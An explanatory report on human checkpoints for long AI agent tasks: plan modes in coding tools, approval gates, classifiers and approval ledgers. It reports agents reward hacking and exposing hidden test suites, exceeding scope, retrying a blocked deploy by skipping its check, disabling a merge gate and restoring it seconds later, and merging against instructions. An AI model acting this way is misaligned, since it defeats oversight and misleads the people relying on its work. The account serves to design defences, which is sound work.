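# Plan Approval and Human Checkpoints in Long AI Agent Tasks

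## What are checkpoints in a long agent task, and what are they for?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps towards a goal someone has set. It can read and edit files, run programs, and query and change databases, sometimes for hours while the person who assigned the task does something else. A checkpoint is any point at which a person can review, correct or stop the agent. Some checkpoints come before the work starts, when the person reads the agent's plan. Others come just before a risky action or at intervals along the way. Checkpoints give the person a chance to correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours acting on it, or to stop the agent from deleting a database, rather than discovering these mistakes only when the work is finished.

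### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness runs the model's tools, holds its permissions and can pause it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two harnesses that many programmers use. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside them. The model requests a tool call, such as a database query. The harness runs the query, records the result, and assembles the next model input from the instructions, the task and a selection of what has happened so far. The model then makes another request. The recorded sequence of actions and observations from one run is its trajectory, which can be long. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 large software tasks, reports a median of 2,347 steps.

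This division of labour makes checkpoints possible. The model only sends requests, and the harness acts on the database, so an engineer can make the harness wait for a person's answer before acting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, places constraints, monitoring and control points in the harness rather than in the model. A pause that the harness enforces holds however the model interprets its task, whereas a written instruction to ask first works only as long as the model follows it.

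When the loop's history grows too long for the model's input, the harness compresses or trims the older parts. Xiang and colleagues point out that the model may then lose track of its progress, repeat work, or declare the job complete before it is. Their concern is lost progress, but the model could plausibly also lose track of a condition that the person set at the start.

### How long the tasks have become

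The length of a task can mean how long it takes a human expert or how long the agent runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the human expert's time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty and doesn't show how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an "eight-hour task" in this literature may keep an agent busy for only an hour or two.

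Some people now give AI agents tasks that would take a person a full working day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. However, a model estimated the hours. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) also noted that the sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their queries. The share includes users who made only one such request, whether or not the agent completed it.

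The best recent figures on how often agents finish delegated work come from OpenAI's own researchers. In October 2026, their agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so about two thirds still failed or needed a person. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period.

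Models look more capable on cleaner tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, the newest models complete tasks that take a human about a working week, though most of those human times are estimates. It also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, of how long a task can be if models must complete real assigned work with 80% reliability. The limit is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also examines quality. It tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none produced work that met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

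Agents now commonly run for several hours at a time in the places that use them most. Desai and colleagues allowed two to ten hours per task for work they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and no system they tested in the first half of 2026 succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. The Rundown AI reports that in October the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Nobody watches that much work step by step. Outside the company, though, roughly two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time during the June week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

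### Two routes to the wrong goal

Take a task of an ordinary office kind. A company's nightly sales report takes 50 minutes to run. An analyst gives an agent eight hours to get it under 10 minutes without changing any figure, and supplies a timing test so that the agent can measure its progress. Three things could go wrong:

- The agent plans to drop columns that people rarely use.
- At hour six, with the report still too slow, the agent stores yesterday's results and serves them up again, and the timing test passes.
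- The agent deletes a table in the production database, the live one that the business runs on, because it wrongly takes the table to be unused.

Dropping the columns and reusing the results are both goal substitution, which means pursuing a different goal from the one the person meant, usually an easier or more measurable one. In the case of the deleted table, the agent is still pursuing the intended goal of a faster report with the same figures, but it is mistaken about a fact.

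The two substitutions arise in different ways. An agent that plans to drop columns has misread the request at the start. It has taken "any figure" to mean the figures people look at, and may then work consistently towards a report the analyst never asked for. A reader who knows what the analyst wanted can find this error in the plan, provided the plan is specific enough to mention columns. An agent that reuses yesterday's results may have understood the request. It tried to speed up the queries, ran short of ideas, and drifted to a target that the test cannot distinguish from the real one. Reading the original plan would not reveal this, because the plan did not include reusing results.

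Reusing the results is also specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task or its score while missing its purpose. Evaluators see it often. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task rules out. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model hide code in its intermediate submissions that exposed a secret test suite, and on another task extract source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on that harness. Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 of their runs with a language model's help and found reward hacking in 13.8%, including attempts that didn't fool the tests.

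Some of Desai and colleagues' tasks closely resemble the sales report. The agent must make a program faster, and the benchmark applies its speed limit only after the program passes a set of correctness checks. Checking correctness first would also help the analyst. A check that compares every column of the new report with the old one would reveal the missing columns. But it might well miss the reused results, because they would be correct if the check ran on yesterday's sales. The fault would appear the following night, when the report would run quickly but show the previous day's results.

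How often agents overreach depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but the test covers only one kind of overreach, and OpenAI designed it with a known incident in mind. An agent that presents stale results doesn't exceed its permissions, so this improvement does little to solve the analyst's problem.

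### Plan approval, approval gates and check-ins

Plan approval is a checkpoint before execution. The person sees a written plan, which ideally includes the steps, the files and tables the agent expects to change, and how it intends to test the result. They can accept, edit or reject the plan. If the analyst strikes out the line about columns at this point, the agent loses only a few minutes of preparation. However, the plan shows only what the agent intends to do, because it has not yet met the difficulties that might lead it to do something else.

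An approval gate holds one action until a person allows or refuses it. Gates are meant for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, or that affect people or systems outside the task. The person sees the action itself, such as a command to delete a database table, and often the agent's reason for it. The gate shows only one step out of perhaps thousands, so to judge the command, the person has to know or find out whether anything still depends on that table.

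A check-in is a checkpoint during execution. It may happen on a schedule, at a milestone, when the agent asks a question, or when the person interrupts. Johnston and colleagues describe people who run several agents working in this last way, following progress across the separate threads and stepping in when an agent needs clarification, review or correction. At a check-in the person can see what the agent has done so far, in anything from a short summary to the full trajectory, and can redirect the work, have the agent undo part of it, or stop the run.

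Each of the three errors has a checkpoint that suits it best.

| Error | How it arises | Checkpoint that could stop it | What happens at the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping rarely used columns | The agent misreads the request | Plan approval | An edit to a query is too routine for a gate; a check-in may find it, after hours of work |
| Reusing yesterday's results | The agent drifts to an easier target | Check-in after hour six | The plan does not contain it; saving a file of results looks harmless at a gate |
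| Deleting a production table | The agent is wrong about a fact | Approval gate | The plan may mention only "cleanup"; a check-in finds the table already gone |

The check-in and the gate work only if the details are right. A check-in at hour four would be too early, since the agent would still be legitimately tuning queries, two hours before anything went wrong. A check-in at hour seven would come in time, but only if the analyst looks at where the report gets its numbers. A summary stating that the run now takes three minutes and the test passes would be true but wouldn't reveal the problem. The gate stops the deletion only if whoever configured the harness put deletions on the list of actions to hold.

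Engineers were debating when a machine should wait for a person long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. The distinction that matters most for checkpoints is between levels five and six. At level five the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level six it tells the person in time to stop it and goes ahead unless they do. Charles Billings, who worked on cockpit automation at NASA, called these management by consent and management by exception. An approval gate works by consent, and an agent that keeps going while its user is free to interrupt works by exception. Plan approval is a mixture, since the person consents once and the hours of action that follow usually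 run by exception. The two arrangements lead to different results when nobody answers. If the agent needs consent to delete the table and asks at three in the morning, the table is still there when the analyst wakes up, but the agent may have sat idle for hours. If the analyst instead has ten minutes to veto the deletion, the table is gone by ten past three.

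## How does a plan-then-execute mode work?

In a plan-then-execute mode, the agent studies the task without changing anything, writes a plan, and waits for the person to approve it. Most coding tools call this plan mode. The harness enforces some of these steps, while others are only instructions to the model, and the two can look much the same on screen.

### From the request to the first edit

Claude Code's sequence is the easiest to follow because Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* details what the harness blocks and when. The analyst with the slow sales report types the request and switches to plan mode with a keystroke or by starting the message with "/plan". The model can also switch by itself, as the programmer Armin Ronacher found in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). Claude Code requires a plan only if someone has made plan mode the default. Otherwise, a person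 or the model decides whether the task needs one.

Next the agent reads the report's code and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, to see how the report works and which parts take the most time. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, Claude Code's harness blocks edits to the source files until the person approves a plan. Shell commands are harder to restrict, since a single command can list a folder or overwrite everything in it. By default, where a feature called auto mode is available, a model called the classifier, separate from the one doing the planning, judges whether to allow or block the commands. Where auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code asks the person about any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones.

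However, the harness does not enforce plan mode in Claude Code terminal sessions where the bypass permissions setting is available, even if the person hasn't turned that setting on. The setting skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. The model is still instructed not to edit files, but if it tries to, the edit goes through without a prompt.

This exception may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. When Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode in December 2025, he found a prompt, a plan file and a tool for leaving the mode, but no other enforcement. The file-editing tool was still available, and the agent used it to write the plan. Anthropic may have added the blocks since then, but Ronacher also habitually ran the agent with all permissions granted, which still leaves plan mode unenforced in the terminal.

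While exploring, the agent can ask the person questions. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for this, and no permission mode answers for the person, although one mode meant for unattended runs refuses the question. The harness can therefore make the agent wait for an answer, but the model still has to decide to ask. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review plans, cites research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave vague requests unresolved. It would help the analyst if the agent asked whether "any figure" includes columns that hardly anyone opens, but an agent that has already taken the phrase to mean the popular columns has no reason to ask.

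The agent then writes the plan, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple headings and lists. The plan's contents depend on the agent's instructions. The prompt that Ronacher examined specified a plan short enough to scan but detailed enough to carry out, with the paths of the main files to change and only the recommended approach. Leaving out the alternatives keeps the plan short, but the reader can't see what the agent considered and rejected.

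At the review step, the harness takes over again. Claude Code shows the plan and waits. The analyst can edit the plan in a text editor, or choose to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The harness can't make the analyst read the plan, and the analyst can easily approve it by accident, because Shift+Tab, which changes modes everywhere else in the terminal version, approves the plan at this prompt.

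In Claude Code, approving a plan also changes what the agent may do without asking. The analyst can choose to review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. If the session started with bypass permissions turned on, the auto mode option is replaced by one that turns off all further prompts.

In auto mode, the agent can edit any file in its working folder, except a set of protected configuration files, without a check by the person or the classifier. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands, still go to the classifier. These permissions don't depend on what the plan says, so if the analyst approved changes to one query, the agent can edit the other files in the folder just as freely. Approval lifts the restrictions on the agent's tools, and the plan is then only an instruction, which the agent might not follow.

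An optional setting also lets the analyst clear the planning conversation on approval, so the agent starts work with the plan but without the discussion behind it. If the analyst had mentioned in passing that finance needs the discount column every quarter, the agent would still have that information only if it had written it into the plan. Auto mode encourages the model to continue without asking clarifying questions, so a gap in the plan is less likely to come up again once work starts.

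### How the products differ

Codex separates planning from permissions. In OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, as of May 2026, one command switches to plan mode and another sets what Codex can do without asking. The description of plan mode does not include a block on edits. In March, OpenAI recommended read-only permissions for people who want to plan without making changes, so someone who needs that guarantee would use them together with plan mode.

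OpenAI's developers also found that software can have trouble detecting when a plan is finished. In January 2026, Codex treated any ordinary message at the end of the agent's turn as the plan, so it could ask "Implement this plan?" too early. OpenAI (2026) then changed the model's instructions so that it first presents a summary of three to five points and drafts the full plan only after the person approves the summary. The developers may have changed this since, but a short summary would help the analyst, because "Remove unused columns" would be easier to notice in a list of four points than on page three of a long plan.

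Cursor's guide *Plan Mode* describes an agent that asks questions, does research, and then writes a plan. The user edits the plan and clicks to build it. The guide predates the editor's change of name. SpaceX bought the company, and on November 30, 2026, Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that the product was now called Grok Build. The editor keeps Cursor's harness, which now also runs SpaceX's separate terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

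According to *Plan Mode*, xAI's July 2026 guide to its terminal tool, the harness rejects every edit except to the plan file, even if the user has told the tool to approve everything. The block covers only the editing tools, so the agent can still write to a file through the shell. It also doesn't apply to subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of the work. The tool has moved to Cursor's harness since xAI wrote the guide, so its behaviour may have changed.

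| Tool and date of guidance | What holds back changes during planning | How the person revises the plan | What approval does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | The harness blocks edits; the classifier or the person checks shell commands. Instruction only in terminal sessions where bypass permissions is available | In a text editor, or by asking for changes | Starts work under the permissions the person picks |
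| Codex, January to May 2026 | Read-only permissions, which the person sets separately from plan mode | In conversation | Starts implementation; permissions remain a separate setting |
| Cursor editor, August 2026 | The guide specifies no block | In conversation or in the plan file | Starts the build |
| Grok Build terminal tool, July 2026 | The harness rejects edits; shell commands and subagents follow the ordinary permissions | By commenting on lines or asking for changes | Unlocks the editing tools |

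Google took a different approach with its terminal agent, Gemini CLI. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe a mode that limits the agent to a subset of its tools, so that it can search and read but can't modify project files. This is easier to reason about than a rule for checking each command, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The analyst can apply the same principle to the production database by giving the agent a read-only login, which works with any of these products, whatever their plan modes do.

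People can also plan without a special mode. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* explains how to add a planning document to the project and an instruction file that tells Codex when to use it. OpenAI reports that a very similar document let Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The method relies entirely on the model following instructions, even on very long runs, where a misunderstanding can do damage for the longest.

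### Specification-first tools

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, and Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, divide the plan into several documents. Felder and colleagues describe the sequence as a specification, a technical plan and a task list, with each reviewed before the agent generates the next. The specification covers what the result must do, the technical plan covers how to build it, and the task list breaks the work into steps.

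For the sales report, the specification might contain the line "the report shows the same figures for all actively used columns". The analyst could correct "all actively used columns" before the agent had designed anything, without needing to understand a database query. In a combined plan, the same misunderstanding might be harder to spot among file names and technical steps.

Splitting the plan can introduce errors, though. The specification could correctly require every column while the technical plan leaves some out, and the analyst would notice only by comparing the two. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had trouble with this kind of work, wanting to cross-reference two documents while facing hundreds of lines in a terminal. Three approvals also take more of the analyst's time than one, which is hard to justify for a small change.

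### What makes a plan reviewable

A plan can be accurate without making clear what the reader most needs to know. Suppose the analyst's agent writes: "Step 3: simplify the final query so that it selects only the fields the report needs." The agent has decided to drop columns, but only the word "needs" indicates this, so the step looks like sensible cleanup.

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, to make such choices visible. They first interviewed 10 software practitioners about how they use plans. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Readers can't tell from a polished plan that the agent has missed facts like these.

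Waypoint's format requires the agent to state what it knows and how it knows it. The plan starts with the expected result and a list of what is out of scope. It then records which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected, and which it couldn't reach.

The agent next lists its assumptions and labels each one by its support: evidence in the project's files, with the file and relevant part named; a named outside source; a check it plans to run later; or only its own assertion. If the project's files don't support an assumption, the agent must either link it to a later check or explain what happens if it is false.

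For each important decision, the agent gives its reason and the alternatives it rejected. It can flag decisions that depart from the request, the existing code or common practice, or that affect something sensitive, such as a security boundary. Each phase ends with a list of pass-or-fail criteria, which Waypoint calls a gate, though it is not an approval gate. If a test can settle a criterion, the agent gives the command and the expected result. It marks the other criteria, such as whether a page looks right, for a person to judge. The technical detail the agent needs for the work is in collapsed sections that the reader can open.

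A short plan for the sales report in this format might look like this:

Suppose an agent must cut the run time of a nightly sales report from 50 minutes to under 10 without changing any figure. Its plan puts the report's schedule and layout out of scope. The plan lists what the agent inspected (the report's query, its scheduling script and 30 days of query logs) and what it could not inspect (the spreadsheets that other teams build from the report). It then states two assumptions. The first, that lookups in the returns and discounts tables take 42 of the 50 minutes, is supported by timings in the report's log file. The second, that nobody needs the 11 columns that no query has used in 30 days, is marked as unsupported, and if it is false, some readers lose figures they rely on. The agent decides to remove the 11 columns and both lookups, which brings the run down to about 8 minutes. It rejects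 keeping the columns and adding indexes to the two tables, because the run would still take about 25 minutes. The plan also records the stakes of this decision, which are that other teams read the report. To pass the gate for phase 1, the timing test must finish in under 10 minutes, the comparison script must find no differences in any remaining column, and a person must check that the report opens correctly in the sales team's spreadsheet.

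The dropped columns are now hard to miss. Decision 1 states the removal, and Assumption 2 shows that it is based on a guess. The research boundary shows why the guess is weak, since 30 days of logs wouldn't include a column that finance opens once a quarter. The gate could still mislead the analyst, because criterion (b) compares only the remaining columns and would pass with 11 columns missing.

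Decision 1 has no flag for departing from the request. An agent that has misread the request believes it is complying, so it would have no reason to raise one. Listing assumptions is easier because the agent only has to write down what it is relying on. Waypoint's instructions tell the agent to reread its draft in a separate pass and look for unstated premises. Because the same model does this check, it could still miss a premise that it takes for granted.

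Waypoint's viewer shows each assumption and decision as a separate item that the analyst can reject or comment on. The analyst could reject Assumption 2 and rewrite criterion (b) to require every column of the old report, with every value matching. The agent then revises the plan. It can start from the rejected alternative, though 25 minutes is still far too slow. Waypoint keeps the earlier version and the comments as a read-only record. It treats anything the analyst doesn't reject as accepted, so an analyst who skims past Assumption 2 has agreed to it. Felder and colleagues chose this default so that reviewers wouldn't have to click through a series of confirmations.

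The pass-or-fail criteria remain useful after approval and can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The analyst could require the agent to add a test sale to a copy of the database, run the report on that copy and confirm that the sale appears. A report that reuses yesterday's results would fail this check. Waypoint instructs the agent to attach the command and its output to each criterion it checks, give a reason if it overrides a failed check, and leave the human-judged criteria open. The agent is still checking its own work, and Felder and colleagues recommend that the record distinguish the agent's account from any independent check.

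All of this depends on the model following instructions. Waypoint runs on top of an existing agent such as Claude Code or Codex, using an instruction file that puts the agent into its read-only planning phase and defines the format. Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 developers, who spent longer on review than with the ordinary plan modes.

### A fixed plan or one that keeps changing

When the analyst accepts a plan, Waypoint locks that version and the agent carries it out alone. Before coding starts in HULA, another research system, engineers must likewise approve a plan of which files will change. A fixed plan suits someone who wants to do something else while the agent runs. It also gives them a clear record of what they agreed to, which they can compare with the finished work.

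The weakness of a plan-then-execute mode is that the agent learns things during the work that it couldn't have known beforehand. Felder and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's view that a plan is a resource people interpret as they act, and doesn't fully determine what they do. Their interviewees made the same point in practical terms, saying that requirements can change during implementation and that exploratory work stays partly uncertain however carefully someone plans it.

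Cocoa, a research system by Kevin Feng and colleagues (2026), treats the plan as a document that the person and the agent keep sharing. Felder and colleagues write that users can change the steps, divide them between themselves and the agent, inspect intermediate results and replan during the work. In the sales report example, the analyst might ask other teams which columns they use while the agent measures the lookups. If finance says it needs all 11 columns, the analyst changes the next step before the agent reaches it.

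This way of working can correct errors that neither side could have seen at the start. But the analyst has to stay involved, which loses much of the benefit of delegating eight hours of work. It can also become unclear what the analyst has approved. After a dozen small revisions, the plan may be very different from the original, even though each change looked reasonable when the analyst made it.

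Cursor's guidance falls between the two. When the result isn't what the person wanted, Cursor advises them to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. It says this is often faster than correcting an agent partway through. That works well for code, where the editor can restore the old files, but it wouldn't bring back a deleted production table.

A sensible compromise is to let the agent change its steps freely but require it to keep to the plan's terms. Felder and colleagues propose that tools keep the scope, assumptions and evidence visible and request renewed approval when they change. The agent could then try a different index without asking, but would need approval before removing a column. In Claude Code, the person or the model decides whether to return to planning during a run, so an agent that doesn't recognise the removal as a change of scope would carry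 on.

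## How do approval gates before consequential actions work?

An agent that doesn't recognise a change of scope won't stop to ask about it. An approval gate avoids this problem because the harness checks each tool call and holds those that need approval.

### How the harness sorts actions

If every action needed approval, the analyst would have to approve each file the agent opened. The harness therefore lets some actions run freely, such as reading the report's query. Others run with notice, meaning the harness carries them out and shows the person what changed so they can undo it. Claude Code has a mode that handles file edits this way, and the person reviews them afterwards. The remaining actions wait for approval. People can also write rules that forbid an action in every mode.

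One criterion for sorting actions is whether they can be undone. This can depend on the circumstances as well as the command. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless if the person has saved everything, but otherwise it destroys work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved changes before running such a command.

An action's effects outside the task also matter. Adding an index to a test copy of the sales database affects only the agent's own work, but adding one to the production database could slow down other teams' queries while the index builds. By default, Claude Code's classifier treats the working folder and the online repositories already connected to it as trusted, and everything else as external.

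The hardest criterion to apply is whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Ownership helps settle some of these cases. Claude Code's default rules let an agent delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but not a database or similar resource it didn't create, unless the user named that resource.

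Applied to the sales report, the criteria might give this result:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who else does it affect? | Did the analyst authorise it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report's query | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes, by assigning the task | Runs freely |
| Rewrite the query in the project folder | Yes, from version control | Nobody until it goes live | Yes | Runs with notice |
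| Add an index to the production database | Yes, by removing it | Everyone using the table | Not clearly | Waits for approval |
| Delete a production table | Only from a backup | Anyone who depends on it | No | Waits for approval |

Users tend to loosen these categories to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written rules that pre-approve shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules remove most of the protection because they cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

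### What an approval request should show

Someone who reads only the text of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, the project's own build script makes the same command delete the source code and its history.

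Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container first. It records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A language model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the previous state.

One test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approving model saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it also saw a report of the tool's effects, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approver was a model, but a person reading the same text would lack the same information.

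In one case resembling the analyst's problem, a database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user wanted. But the method can't undo anything that happens outside the container, so the analyst's agent would have to try its deletion on a copy of the production database.

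A useful request to the analyst might state that the agent wants to delete "returns_old", a production database table with 1.2 million rows, and that another team's monthly reconciliation read the table 19 days ago. It might add that the last backup ran overnight, that the analyst's instructions don't mention the table or any deletion, and that the agent can continue without deleting it. Ideally, the harness would look up the facts about the table, because the agent wrongly believes that nobody uses it, and a request based on the agent's own account would repeat that mistake.

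### What happens after a refusal or no answer

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for enforcing approvals in which the reviewer can approve, edit or reject an action. Editing is useful when the agent's aim is reasonable but its method is too drastic. The analyst could change the command so that it renames the table. Anything that still depends on the old name will fail, but the analyst can restore it in seconds.

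After a rejection, the harness usually reports to the agent that the action didn't run, and the agent looks for another way to continue. If the rejection includes a reason, such as another team's use of the table, the agent can leave the table alone. Without a reason, it might try a different command with the same effect. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to deploy software to production, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Claude Code instructs the model not to work around a refusal, but the gate still has to examine the next attempt.

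Some automatic gates stop checking an agent's proposals after a set number of rejections. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes one for agents that handle customer requests, such as changing a booking. The gate can return a proposed change to the agent twice, and then the agent's next proposal runs without a check. This prevents an overly strict gate from trapping the agent in a loop. With the full system, the share of telecoms tasks that agents completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but results on airline tasks were mixed. The two-rejection limit would be a poor rule for deleting a database table, because an agent that kept proposing the deletion could carry it out on the third attempt.

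When no answer arrives, the safe default for an irreversible action is to refuse it. Claude Code does this when its classifier returns no decision, for example because the check timed out. In unattended runs that start in manual mode, it also refuses actions that need approval if nobody has set up a way to approve them. The agent can leave the table in place and work on something else until morning. A harness could save the refused request for the analyst to decide on later.

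Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that approval pauses in some agent frameworks do not stop work running in parallel.

### Tying an approval to the exact action and evidence

Suppose the analyst approves a script that deletes one table, and the agent then edits the script to delete two before running it. A log entry recording that the analyst approved the deletion would look the same with or without the edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design prevents the edited script from running under the original approval by checking the approval against the action immediately before the action runs.

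When the analyst approves the script, the system stores the decision in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The entry includes the evidence the analyst saw, the version of the approval policy in force, and a fingerprint of the script, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If the agent later changes even one character of the script, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the ledger.

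A separate program called the commit adapter then carries out the deletion. It alone holds the database password, so the agent can't go around it. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

- The run passed through the required approval step on the path it actually took.
- The decision belongs to the policy version and the state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
- The script's fingerprint matches the approved one. If the reviewer edited the script, the adapter requires the edited version.
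- If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the circumstances match and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve. If an automatic rule made the decision, the checks that the rule requires have passed.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the system may request a new review. But none of these conditions involves checking the live database. If another team started using the table after the analyst approved the deletion, the fingerprint would still match. A short expiry time or a final check for recent use would reduce that risk.

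The fourth condition deals with a common shortcut, letting one approval cover later actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed past records to see how much human review this could safely save. Reusing decisions only when the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided just 0.9% of 33,056 code reviews. Broader exemptions save more work but are riskier. In a set of Wikipedia translations, the researchers tested a rule that skipped review for short, supposedly low-risk passages. In about 63% of the cases it added, the rule's decision differed from the recorded human one. Many of those differences may have been minor improvements in wording, but the rule clearly covered passages that people wanted to change.

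The design has been tested on past records and on 999 artificial workflow plans, but not yet in a real deployment. It correctly identified every missing or misplaced approval step in the artificial plans. The password requirement may be the hardest part to adopt. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

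### Does an approval record show that a person decided?

A valid record can still leave it unclear who made the decision. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 12 weeks of software development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its product.

From October 3, its rules required approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test before a change could enter the main version of the code. Over the next two weeks, all 263 changes from people's accounts met both requirements, but for 71 of them, an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account.

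Manji made some of the decisions behind these 71 approvals and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents working as reviewers. Neither Manji nor the platform recorded which were which. The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers, at least one of whom used agents to read changes and draft reviews. That engineer checked the agents' findings and made the final decision, but the record didn't show this either.

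The approvals also didn't record everything the reviewer meant. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer who has a condition should request changes instead of approving.

Agents could also weaken the gate itself, because Manji's account could change its settings. On September 29, before the company began enforcing the rule continuously, an agent's script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions offered little protection. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes anyway.

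Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the gate's settings. The case covers one small company, and its author managed both engineers, who may have been reluctant to criticise. But any team whose agents use people's accounts could have the same problem, and it wouldn't show in the team's records.

### Auto mode: a classifier in place of a person

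Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier's decisions. Anthropic introduced it because users were approving almost every manual prompt (93% in March 2026). Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but people who click "approve" all day may stop reading the prompts. Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the Visual Studio Code editor.

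Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's rules allow. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command. The second tier contains edits to files in the project folder, which run without a check because the user can review and reverse them. All other actions fall into the third tier and go to the classifier. These include most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

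The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning and may reverse the decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a mistaken agent could write a persuasive argument for a bad action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file might contain text designed to manipulate the classifier.

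This has a drawback in the analyst's case. If the agent looked up the table's recent use and misread the result, the classifier couldn't correct the mistake because it wouldn't have the result. It could still block the deletion because the analyst had never named the table.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, and auto mode resumes once they approve the action. If the run is unattended and Claude Code has no way to ask, the agent skips the action and carries on.

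Users can also write a rule that always sends a certain command to a person, even in auto mode. It matches the command as written, so a rule about deleting tables could miss a deletion inside a script. The script would then normally go to the classifier.

### How often auto mode is wrong

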